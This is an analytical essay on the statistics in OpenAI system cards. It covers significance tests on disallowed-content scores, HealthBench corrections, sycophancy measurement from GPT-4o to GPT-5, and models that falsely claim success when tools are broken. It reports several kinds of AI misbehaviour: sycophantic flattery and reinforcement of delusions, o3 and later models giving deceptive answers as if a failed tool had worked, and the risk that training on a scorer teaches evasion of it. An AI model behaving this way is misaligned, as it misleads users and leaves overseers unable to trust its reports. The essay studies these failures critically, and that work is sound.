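When OpenAI introduced the length adjustment in May 2026, it also changed its implementation of HealthBench. It recomputed its older models' scores and warned that they might differ from those in earlier cards. HealthBench scores from 2025 cards are therefore not directly comparable with the newer ones.

On 22 September 2026, 19 days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores to correct a "misconfiguration". It did not say what had been wrong, and the revised table shows only the new values. A blog post by the software company Vellum gives an older adjusted score for Astra on Professional of 63.4, compared with the corrected score of 64.7. If 63.4 was the score in the original card, the correction raised Astra's lead over Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2.

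OpenAI deserves credit for dating the correction and placing a notice at the start of the card's HealthBench section. Keeping the old values visible and naming the setting at fault would have helped readers judge whether the same mistake might affect other results.

The scores for GPT-5.5 and the three GPT-5.6 models are identical in the July and September cards, including the average number of characters per answer. OpenAI therefore probably copied these results from the July card, as it seems to have done with older disallowed-content scores. So the comparison between Sol and Astra seems to combine runs made at different times, and it is valid only if both used the same settings.

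### What outsiders can check

HealthBench is public, so other organisations can repeat the measurement. NAVER's scores imply that Sol's answers average about 1,700 characters on Hard and 3,100 on Professional, which closely match the 1,751 and 3,228 that OpenAI reported.

The scores themselves agree less closely. On HealthBench Hard, NAVER measured a raw score of 38.6 for Sol without extended reasoning and 36.1 with it, while OpenAI reported 31.1. NAVER used a different grader, GPT-5-mini, and warns that its scores are not directly comparable with those in the original HealthBench reports. To test OpenAI's improvement claim, an outsider would need to run both the old and new models, score their answers with one grader, then rescore them with another to see whether the ranking holds.

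Publishing a test also makes it easier to train for. NAVER reports that the developers of Cura 1T, another medical model, used feedback from HealthBench to refine their training data and choose between versions of the model. A high score may then partly reflect familiarity with the test. Outsiders can rerun HealthBench on a finished model, but they cannot tell from the score how much the developer used the test while building it.

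## GPT-5.5 Instant and declines called not statistically significant

OpenAI gives no confidence intervals with its HealthBench scores, but in May 2026 it applied a significance test to its disallowed-content scores. The test gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, a difference is significant if its p-value is below 5%. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, and put an asterisk beside the significant changes. The newer model scored lower in six of the eight categories, but only two of those declines were marked as significant.

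| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change (points) | Asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.925 | 0.934 | +0.9 | |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.927 | 0.957 | +3.0 | |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | −5.7 | |
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | −7.7 | |
| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.878 | −0.6 | |
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.703 | −16.4 | yes |
| Sexual | 0.857 | 0.806 | −5.1 | yes |
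| Sexual content involving minors | 0.845 | 0.810 | −3.5 | |

OpenAI concluded that the new model was "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" in every category except gore and sexual content. For sexual content, it cited an additional safeguard outside the model meant to keep graphic erotic text from reaching users. OpenAI also restricts sexual content and gore for users it believes are under 18.

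The results called "comparable" therefore include a 7.7-point decline on hate, which is larger than the statistically significant decline on sexual content, and a drop from a perfect score on extremism. Neither result shows that performance stayed the same.

### How McNemar's test works

OpenAI used an exact paired McNemar test, in which both models answer the same prompts. Each prompt then falls into one of four groups:

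| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model passes** | both pass | *b* prompts |
| **Old model fails** | *c* prompts | both fail |

Prompts on which the models agree carry no information about which model is safer, so the test uses only the *b* + *c* discordant prompts, on which they differ. If the models were equally safe, each discordant prompt would be equally likely to count against either one, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that *m* = *b* + *c* tosses would split at least as unevenly as *b* and *c* did:

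p = 2 × [C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,s)] / 2^m

Here *s* is the smaller of *b* and *c*, and C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *m*. If the result exceeds 1, p is 1.

The same fall in the score can produce very different p-values. Suppose a new model fails eight more prompts than the old one. If it has eight new failures (prompts the old model passed) and no new passes, p is 0.008. If it has twelve new failures and four new passes, p is 0.08. The printed scores give only the difference between new failures and new passes, so readers usually can't repeat the test.

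### The extremism result

Readers can repeat the test for extremism because GPT-5.3 Instant passed every prompt, which makes *c* zero. They also need the number of prompts. OpenAI does not give it, but the scores suggest 53. The four models in the table scored 1.000, 0.981, 1.000 and 0.943, which match 53, 52, 53 and 50 passes out of 53. A set of 106 prompts would also fit, but GPT-5.5 Instant would then have failed six, and its score would have an asterisk. The estimate of 53 assumes that OpenAI graded one answer per prompt.

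GPT-5.5 Instant therefore seems to have failed three prompts that its predecessor passed. If either model were equally likely to be the one that failed each prompt, the chance of all three failures falling on the same model would be 2 × (1/2)³, so p = 0.25.

| New failures, with none fixed | Score on 53 prompts | p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.943 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.925 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.906 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.887 | 0.031 |

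The decline would have counted as significant only if there were at least six new failures, about 11% of the set. If the old model never failed such prompts and the new one had a true failure rate of 10%, the test would miss the decline 56% of the time. If the new model's true failure rate was 5.7%, as OpenAI measured, the test would miss the decline about 92% of the time.

In April, OpenAI's larger GPT-5.5 model had apparently failed four extremism prompts that GPT-5.4 passed. If the two results were independent, together they would amount to seven new failures and no new passes, giving p = 0.016. They probably aren't independent, since the two models may have failed some of the same prompts. Still, two such declines within two weeks are a reason to test extremism on more prompts.

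An earlier version of the test was probably larger. The extremism scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), such as 0.922 and 0.989, are consistent with a set of 90 prompts. Six new failures would be less than 7% of a set that size.

### Why some smaller declines are significant

The size of the set probably also explains why the decline on sexual content has an asterisk and the larger one on hate does not. A decline can't be significant at the 5% level unless the new model fails at least six more prompts than the old one. The sexual-content set must have at least about 115 prompts for a 5.1-point decline to equal six of them. The two models' hate scores fit a set of 52 prompts, with 47 and 43 passes. If that is the true size, the decline is four prompts, which is too few to be significant.

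Whether the decline on gore gets an asterisk depends on which score OpenAI uses for GPT-5.3 Instant. The model scored 0.781 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), published in March, which called the category "graphic violence or physical injury". By May its score had risen to 0.867. GPT-5.5 Instant's score is 16.4 points below the May score but only 7.8 points below the March score. The March score and GPT-5.5 Instant's score are consistent with 50 and 45 passes on 64 prompts, and a difference of five prompts would not have received an asterisk.

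The two cards rank the older models differently on gore. In the March card, GPT-5.3 Instant had the lowest score of the three models tested, and OpenAI said the decline had "low statistical significance". In the May card, it scored higher than both its predecessors. OpenAI's caution in March was justified, but the reversal also makes GPT-5.3 Instant an uncertain baseline for the new decline.

### Testing whether two models are equivalent

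A developer that wants to call two models comparable can use an equivalence test. The developer first decides how large a decline would matter, say three percentage points. It then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the models. If the whole interval lies within three points of zero, the developer can claim equivalence with a 5% risk of error. The interval is 90% because the developer must rule out a large rise and a large fall separately, each at the 5% level. If only a decline matters, the developer can use a non-inferiority test, which checks only the lower end of the interval.

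These invented results show how the two kinds of test differ, with a margin of three points:

| 90% interval for the change (points) | Significant difference? | Equivalent? | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to +1 | no | yes | No change large enough to matter |
| −9 to +1 | no | no | The test was too small to tell |
| −9 to −4 | yes | no | The new model is worse |
| −2 to −0.5 | yes | yes | The new model is slightly worse, within the margin |

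The extremism result belongs in the second row. Even if the old model's true failure rate was zero, three failures in 53 are compatible with a decline of up to 14 points at the same confidence level.

The developer must choose the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could choose six points after calculating an interval that ends at −5.8. It must also justify the margin, since a three-point decline may be tolerable for swearing but not for sexual content involving minors.

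Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applies this approach to changes in a model's behaviour after further training. When the test finds no change, Kaplan reports how large a change could still have gone undetected. Kaplan uses five points as a reference margin but acknowledges that it was not fixed before the measurements.

A finding of "no difference" applies only to the settings tested, as one of Kaplan's results shows. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. When the model could reason before answering, it gave acceptable answers to questions about its own self-interest 1.2 points less often than a version trained only on good advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap between the two versions was 30 points.

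Two scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so overlap is not evidence that the models are equivalent. The GPT-5.5 Instant card includes a test of whether answers become more stereotyped when the user has a typically male or female name. The harm score rose by 40%, from 0.0072 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.0101 for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI reported no statistically meaningful difference because the models' confidence intervals overlapped. But for independent samples with 95% intervals of equal width, a difference is significant once it reaches 2.8 times the standard error of either score, while the intervals overlap until it reaches 3.9 times. OpenAI should have calculated a confidence interval for the difference itself.

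### How many prompts a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. For two separate samples, the number of prompts needed per model is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. To detect a fall in the safe-response rate from 95% to 92%, a developer needs about 1,050 prompts per model. With 53 prompts per model, it could reliably detect only a fall of about 18 points or more, from 95% to 77% or lower.

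Testing successive versions of a model on the same prompts should usually reduce the number of prompts needed, because related models tend to fail on similar ones. If the new model fails every prompt the old one failed plus another 3% of the set, about 260 prompts are enough to detect the fall from 95% to 92%. If the two models' failures are unrelated, using the same prompts barely reduces the number.

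*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out these methods for language models. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, recommends testing the question-by-question differences between two models' scores instead of comparing their averages. In a worked example with continuous scores, a paired test needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference, and he suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000.

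A perfect score also has a margin of error. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of about 3/n for the failure rate, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. GPT-5.3 Instant's perfect score on 53 extremism prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.7%. In March, the same model scored 0.981, which matches one failure in 53 prompts.

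A developer needs 300 prompts without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Detecting very rare faults requires much larger tests, such as replays of past conversations.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that safety tests for language models are too noisy, but acknowledge that small prompt sets make research faster and cheaper. Fifty prompts can be enough to show that a new attack works if it succeeds nearly every time. Differences between successive models are usually smaller and take more prompts to detect, and a developer preparing a major release can run more than most academics can.

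### Related prompts and repeated answers

McNemar's test assumes that the prompts are independent. That assumption fails if a set contains several versions of one request, or the same request in several languages. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Results on questions about the same passage tend to be similar, and accounting for this tripled the standard error, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions.

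In two of the tests, Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question, written by a language model, and treated each group of six as a single unit when calculating the uncertainty. OpenAI does not say whether its disallowed-content sets contain related prompts. If they do, its p-values are too low.

Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces the noise from a model's varying responses, but not the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, asking each question ten times lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Because the ten answers do not count as ten independent prompts, a developer should average them first, then compare the models' averages for each prompt.

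With repeated answers, a developer can also run a null test, which compares a model with itself. The true difference is zero, so any gap is noise. Kaplan made 40 such comparisons on questions about self-interest. The two runs typically differed by about three points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance. If OpenAI published a null test for each category, readers could see how much a score varies when the model has not changed.

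Researchers still often report too little uncertainty. In a review of recent work, Kaplan cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. With corrected standard errors, a difference reported as 2.6 standard errors would be only 1.0 to 1.6, which is not statistically significant.

### Grading errors and OpenAI's claim about o1

The p-value is also calculated as if every grader verdict were correct. When a comparison depends on a few failures, one grading mistake can change whether the result is significant. Six new failures with none fixed give p = 0.031, but if the grader wrongly flagged one of them, p rises to 0.063 and the asterisk disappears. OpenAI could largely settle the extremism result by having people read the three answers that apparently failed and publishing what they found. It had already explained GPT-5.5's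 low hate score by investigating the failures.

A grader can be consistent and still be biased. When Kaplan had a model grade 600 replies twice, it gave the same verdict 98.5% of the time, so it added little random noise, but it would have repeated any systematic mistake. The size of such mistakes can also differ between the models being graded. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used graders on more than five million responses and found that the gap between the two graders' attack success rates varied by up to 24 points across models.

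Beyer and colleagues also reanalysed a claim about o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Guan and colleagues presented o1 in a 2024 paper as a "Pareto improvement" over leading models because it refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. This claim requires o1 to be better on both counts. Beyer and colleagues compared o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two public tests. StrongREJECT has 313 harmful prompts, which a model should refuse, and XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

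| Test and grader | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, automated grader | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
| XSTest | 92.8% | 88.8% | 0.12 |
| StrongREJECT, human graders | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

When the automated grader scored the responses, o1 was significantly better than Claude at resisting harmful requests, but its advantage on harmless requests could have been due to chance. The public tests therefore did not establish the claim. When humans graded the responses, o1's advantage on harmful requests was not significant either. The automated grader had underestimated Claude's safety by about 11 points and o1's by less than 5, so its errors produced most of the apparent gap.

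The reanalysis also has limits. Beyer and colleagues estimated the number of correct answers by counting pixels in a published chart, and they used unpaired tests although both models had answered the same prompts. On XSTest, a paired test could give a p-value from 0.002 to about 0.18, depending on how much the two models' mistakes overlapped, which outsiders can't determine without the results for each prompt.

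Beyer and colleagues consider the original paper's findings as a whole "sound and well-supported", but only because Guan and colleagues also tested the models on larger internal sets. For new work, they recommend checking about 100 responses to make sure that the automated grader works for the models being compared.

### Many comparisons at once

Each additional comparison adds a chance of a false alarm. If nothing had changed between the two Instant models, eight independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one asterisk up to 34% of the time. In practice, the rate would be lower because the exact test's false alarm rate is below 5% on small sets.

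Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence. Under Holm's method, the smallest of eight p-values must be at most 0.05/8, or 0.00625, before any result counts as significant. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied the method to nine models' published scores on a 14,042-question test of general knowledge. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant. The largest of those three was 1.3 points. Chandrahas had only average scores, and comparing the models' results question by question might have shown more of the gaps to be significant.

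Correction is a serious problem for safety tests because it makes real declines harder to detect. The extremism result would need nine new failures, or 17% of the set, to pass the stricter threshold on its own. A developer could instead use the uncorrected test for screening and run a larger test on any category it flags. The correction is more appropriate when a developer wants to announce that one category out of many has improved.

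Testing each category separately can also hide a pattern across them. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 Instant on four kinds of image prompts and three kinds of simulated conversation about mental health. The model scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant on all seven, though in one case by only 0.1 points. OpenAI called the image results "on par" and the conversation results "largely comparable". Including the eight categories above, 13 of 15 scores fell. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, at least 13 scores would fall in about one of every 270 such comparisons. The categories are not fully independent, since a single change in the model could affect several of them, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with "comparable".

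Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a gradual decline in the same way. On sexual content involving minors, the last four Instant models scored 0.924, 0.908, 0.845 and 0.810. The last drop has no asterisk, but the total decline is 11.4 points. An unpaired test of the first model against the last gives p = 0.01 if the set has 116 prompts and p = 0.07 if it has 58. Both sizes fit the last two scores. This test is somewhat biased because it was chosen after the decline was visible. OpenAI could avoid this by naming one older model in advance as a permanent baseline.

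### How OpenAI's reporting has changed

OpenAI has become more specific about uncertainty. In the November 2025 card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI described some measurements from live use, including both improvements and declines, as having "low statistical confidence", without giving numbers. In April 2026, it wrote that "for most categories" GPT-5.5's declines were not statistically significant, but did not say which ones were. The GPT-5.5 Instant card names the test and marks the individual results, but gives no significance test for its claimed improvement on HealthBench.

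By October, OpenAI had started publishing standard errors for at least some results. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes the card for an updated version of GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. On OpenAI's test of mental-health conversations, the score fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old version's standard error was similar, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points and p is about 0.03, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance. A paired test would probably be more precise, but readers can do this rough check with the published figures.

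## Sycophancy from GPT-4o to GPT-5

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. A sycophantic model may praise a bad business plan, give up a correct answer when the user objects, or assure someone who behaved badly that they did nothing wrong. In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI reported that sycophancy had fallen by roughly two-thirds or more since GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained the new models to lower a sycophancy score, and it did not publish the test that produced its main figure.

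### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the updated model as "overly flattering or agreeable". The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

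For the update, OpenAI added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before launch, offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy.

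OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings as one measure for judging such trials, so it had partly assessed the update by the same kind of approval it had used to train the model.

### The claim in the GPT-5 card

For GPT-5, OpenAI measured sycophancy directly, in an offline test and in live use:

| Measurement | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline score (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
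| Live use, free users | baseline | −69% | not reported |
| Live use, paid users | baseline | −75% | not reported |

The offline test uses a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could elicit a bad response. The score fell by 64% from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main. OpenAI does not define the scale, so a score of 0.145 could mean that 14.5% of responses were sycophantic, or it could be an average severity between 0 and 1. If it is an average, a lower score might reflect milder flattery in just as many responses.

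The baseline is the most recent GPT-4o at the time, not the update that OpenAI had withdrawn. Scoring the withdrawn update too would have been a useful check on the test. If that update had not scored clearly worse than its replacement, the test would have failed to detect the sycophancy that led to the withdrawal.

### Training on the measured score

OpenAI took conversations representative of real use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. This teaches the model to give responses that the scorer rates as less sycophantic. Those responses will often be more honest, but they can also be sycophantic in ways the scorer misses.

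Suppose that a scorer catches 90% of open flattery but only 20% of quiet agreement, where the model accepts a user's mistaken view without praising them. In this invented example, a developer tests 1,000 responses before and after training:

| | Open flattery | Quiet agreement | All sycophantic responses | Flagged by the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 200 | 110 |
| After training | 20 | 160 | 180 | 50 |

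Training removed the flattery from 80 responses, but in 60 of them the model still sides with the user, now in a more sober tone. The measured rate of sycophancy falls by 55%, while the true rate falls by only 10%.

Real sycophancy tests have similar gaps. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a public test that flags replies for signs such as emotional validation, indirect language and acceptance of the user's framing. *FIGS* (2026) constructed replies that minimised three of ELEPHANT's scores. The replies passed ELEPHANT, but most failed a separate measure of whether validation was well calibrated. They were cold rather than secretly sycophantic, so a developer that rewarded only a low ELEPHANT score could replace sycophancy with coldness.

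A scorer that detects one kind of sycophancy well may also predict the others poorly. *PARROT* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark, Syco-bench, with separate tests for taking sides, mirroring the user, accepting delusions and judging an idea by whose it is. Models' results on these tests correlated only weakly (less than 0.3).

The fall from 0.145 to 0.052 is better evidence of reduced sycophancy if OpenAI kept training and testing well separated. If it used the same conversations and scorer for both, the model might only have learned its training material. A fall on new conversations with the same scorer would show that the improvement extended beyond the training conversations, but the scorer could still miss some kinds of sycophancy. New conversations and an independent scorer, preferably checked against human judgement, would provide the best evidence. OpenAI does not say which of these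 it used. It describes both the training conversations and the test messages as resembling real traffic.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 by rewarding low sycophancy scores, and also trained it against other faults, such as false reports about broken tools. Rewarding a low score is a reasonable way to reduce sycophancy, but after that training, the same score is no longer independent evidence that sycophancy has fallen.

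### Why the live measurement is stronger

In an A/B test, a developer gives some users the new model while others keep the old one. OpenAI used this setup to compare the prevalence of sycophancy in a random sample of responses. Users wrote the messages, so OpenAI could not have trained gpt-5-main on these exact conversations beforehand. Comparing the models over the same period also reduces the risk that a change in users' habits explains the result.

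The reductions of 69% and 75% in live use were at least as large as the 64% fall in the offline test, which is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the test set. If gpt-5-main had only memorised good answers to familiar prompts, its advantage should have shrunk in live use. The live results are weaker evidence that the scorer was reliable, because OpenAI does not say who or what graded the responses. If it used the training scorer again, that scorer could have missed quiet agreement here too.

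OpenAI also gives no sample size or confidence interval. The same 69% reduction could rest on very different amounts of evidence, as these invented counts from two equally large samples show:

| Sycophantic responses, old model | Sycophantic responses, new model | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4 | 6% to 90% |
| 100 | 31 | 54% to 79% |
| 1,000 | 310 | 65% to 73% |

OpenAI also does not report the starting rate, so readers cannot tell how common sycophancy was with either model. It does not define what counted as sycophancy in the live sample, which may have included quiet agreement or only obvious flattery.

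OpenAI called the measurement preliminary, and the card contains no follow-up. Repeating it after several months would show whether the improvement lasted as OpenAI updated the model and users got used to it. A random sample of responses also reveals little about rare, long conversations in which a chatbot gradually reinforces a delusion, and these may do the most harm.

### What OpenAI did not publish

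OpenAI did not publish the sycophancy test's conversations, scoring instructions, or number of items. Without the conversations, outsiders cannot check whether the test covers different kinds of sycophancy or overlaps with the training data. They also cannot see how the messages are worded, which can affect the result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier research in which phrasing a user's input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed measured sycophancy. *SyPS* (2026) found that a model can appear less sycophantic with a neutral prompt yet vary more when the wording changes.

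Without the scoring instructions, outsiders cannot check what counts as a failure or compare the scorer's judgments with their own. OpenAI reports no human check of its sycophancy scorer. The number of items also affects how much a difference in scores means. If the scores are failure rates and the test has 500 items, gpt-5-main failed on 26 and gpt-5-thinking on 20, a difference of six responses.

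In the same card, OpenAI disclosed more about how it tested for factual errors. It took prompts from two public benchmarks, LongFact and FActScore, and used o3 to grade the answers. For each answer, o3 listed the factual claims, searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure. OpenAI published the exact grading prompts in an appendix. An outsider with access to the models could largely repeat this test, although changes to web pages might alter some verdicts.

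Readers therefore have this public test of factual errors as well as OpenAI's private one, which uses realistic ChatGPT prompts. But OpenAI reported only private measurements of sycophancy, although ELEPHANT's data and code had been public since May 2025.

### Reasons for keeping a test private

OpenAI gives no reason for secrecy in its section on sycophancy. Developers generally have three: leakage into training data, users' privacy and misuse.

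Leakage is a serious concern, as the use of HealthBench in developing Cura 1T shows. It is a good reason to withhold some conversations, but withholding them offers little reassurance about a score that the developer itself used in training.

Publishing real conversations also raises privacy concerns, because people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and work. Even academics who favour openness withhold such conversations. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) made its test data and code public, but not the conversations in which participants discussed conflicts from their own lives. OpenAI could address this concern by publishing invented conversations instead.

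The risk of misuse is a stronger reason to withhold details of other tests. Elsewhere in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI leaves out some of its defences against prompt injections because these attacks are adversarial. An attacker would seem to gain little from a list of prompts that elicit flattery.

These reasons don't apply to the number of items, the confidence interval or the scorer's agreement with human graders, all of which OpenAI could publish without revealing any conversations. Auditors could examine the rest confidentially.

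### Independent tests on public prompts

Independent researchers have tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the same public prompts. Their results support OpenAI's claim when sycophancy means open praise, but are mixed when it is defined more broadly.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in conversations that began with 14 opening prompts about conspiracy theories, mania, psychosis and pseudoscience. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. The researchers ran each prompt on both models, in ChatGPT and through the API, making 56 conversations. Two research assistants checked every reply for overt praise or sycophancy and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

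*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives the average scores per turn from that audit. In ChatGPT, sycophancy fell by 53%, from 1.66 for GPT-4o to 0.78 for GPT-5. Through the API, it fell by 61%, from 1.98 to 0.77. These reductions are somewhat smaller than OpenAI's, but the prompts were different and deliberately difficult. Because people graded the replies, the result does not depend on OpenAI's scorer. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn, and it was more likely to be sycophantic than to push back.

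The audit has two important limits. Its definition of sycophancy centres on overt praise, which is probably the easiest form for any scorer to detect and for training to remove. GPT-5's behaviour through the API also seems to have changed after launch, so the findings may not describe the version in OpenAI's card. In results from mid-August 2025, negative behaviours such as escalation and delusion reinforcement were about ten times as common as positive ones such as pushback. When Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the same 14 prompts in early October, positive behaviours were more common by a similar margin.

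Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often a model endorses what the user has done. They used general requests for advice and a set of statements about problematic actions, such as lying or skipping responsibilities. GPT-4o graded the replies. The main rate counts only replies that clearly endorse the action or clearly do not, because human graders could not reliably separate implicit endorsement from neutrality. This excludes most replies, and a different share for each model. The table adds the rate among all graded replies, calculated from the published counts:

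| Prompts and measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, clear verdicts only | 91.3% (577 of 632) | 90.9% (1,186 of 1,305) |
| Advice, all graded replies | 19.4% (577 of 2,981) | 39.3% (1,186 of 3,016) |
| Problematic actions, clear verdicts only | 67.4% (931 of 1,382) | 56.6% (284 of 502) |
| Problematic actions, all graded replies | 14.5% (931 of 6,400) | 4.4% (284 of 6,421) |

On general advice, the endorsement rate either stayed the same or doubled, depending on the denominator. Endorsement is often appropriate there, so an increase doesn't necessarily mean the advice got worse. The results on problematic actions are more relevant to sycophancy, and they improved on both measures. But GPT-5 clearly withheld endorsement in only 218 replies, compared with 451 for GPT-4o. The grader classed most of GPT-5's replies as neutral or implicitly endorsing, so the 70% fall in clear endorsements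 may overstate the improvement.

The researchers also had both models continue roughly 800 of their participants' conversations about personal conflicts. How often each model endorsed users' actions was much closer to the rate for a chatbot told to take the user's side than to the rate for one told to oppose the user. The study does not directly contradict the card, because it tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, whereas OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the GPT-4o of summer 2025.

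Klem and Peters tested a later model, ChatGPT-5.3, on ELEPHANT prompts about interpersonal conflicts. The combined rate across four kinds of sycophancy was 81.6% in the ChatGPT interface and 63.6% through the API. They did not test GPT-4o or GPT-5, so it is not possible to tell from these figures whether sycophancy has risen or fallen since those models. Because the two rates differ by 18 points, a later comparison would have to test every model through the same interface. A single correction factor would not be enough, since Kirgis and colleagues had found more sycophancy through the API than in ChatGPT for GPT-4o, but almost no difference for GPT-5.

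## False reports about broken tools, from o3 to GPT-6 Astra

When a tool fails or a task is impossible, a language model sometimes answers as if it had succeeded. For example, if a user asks for today's exchange rate while the search tool is down, the model may give a figure and imply that it looked it up. OpenAI found that its reasoning model o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions or completed tasks when it had not.

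In August 2025, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive responses in 11% of cases when its browsing tool was broken, compared with 61% for o3. Thirteen months later, OpenAI reported that when the search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in 77.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6%. The higher rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for gpt-5-thinking could mean that the fault had returned or that the later test was stricter.

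### Training on impossible tasks

OpenAI attributes part of the problem to reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader can't distinguish finished work from a convincing false claim to have finished it, both get high scores. The model can then learn to bluff even when its reasoning shows uncertainty.

For GPT-5, OpenAI tried to reverse this incentive. It gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as a missing network connection. In others, OpenAI disabled a tool the model needed or made it return error codes. OpenAI also removed material that requests depended on, such as the image a question was about.

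It then compared the model with o3 on four tests:

| Test | Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Relative fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding Deception | Deceptive responses | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Browsing Broken Tools | Deceptive responses | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| CharXiv Missing Image | Deceptive responses | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| AbstentionBench | Recall (higher is better) | 44% | 53% | 16% |

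CharXiv Missing Image takes chart questions from an existing benchmark and removes the images. AbstentionBench, a public test by Kirichenko and colleagues, checks whether a model declines to answer questions that are underspecified, badly posed or unanswerable. Recall is the share of these questions on which the model abstains, so failures to abstain fell from 56% to 47%.

The coding, browsing and missing-image tests closely match the training. As with the sycophancy score, a large gain on behaviour that training directly rewarded is weak evidence of a broader change. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking was less deceptive than o3 on 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle in the coding test, so the gain did not come from one easy obstacle. But if training included all 11 kinds, the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new one.

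### Signs of narrow learning

The score on the public test changed least, by nine percentage points, compared with 30 to 78 points on the other three tests. One would expect this if GPT-5 had learned to recognise particular situations, such as an error code or a missing image, without becoming much more likely to report its limits in general.

Another public test, SimpleQA, gives some support to this reading. OpenAI's models answered its short factual questions without web access. gpt-5-thinking was often wrong but apparently rarely declined to answer. It answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, which leaves about 5% declined. o3 answered 54% correctly and 46% incorrectly, which leaves none.

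By contrast, the rates for the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini imply that it declined about 52% of the questions on this public test, compared with about 1% for its predecessor, o4-mini. OpenAI describes the training on impossible tasks only for gpt-5-thinking, so it is unclear whether that training caused the increase.

The difference between the four deception tests also does not prove narrow learning, because the tests measure different things. A deception rate counts misleading responses, while recall counts abstentions. If a model answers an unanswerable question with an openly labelled guess, its recall falls but its deception rate does not rise. The tests also differ in difficulty, since a missing image is easy to notice but a model may not recognise that a question rests on a false assumption. It would then fail through ignorance, which honesty training would not help much.

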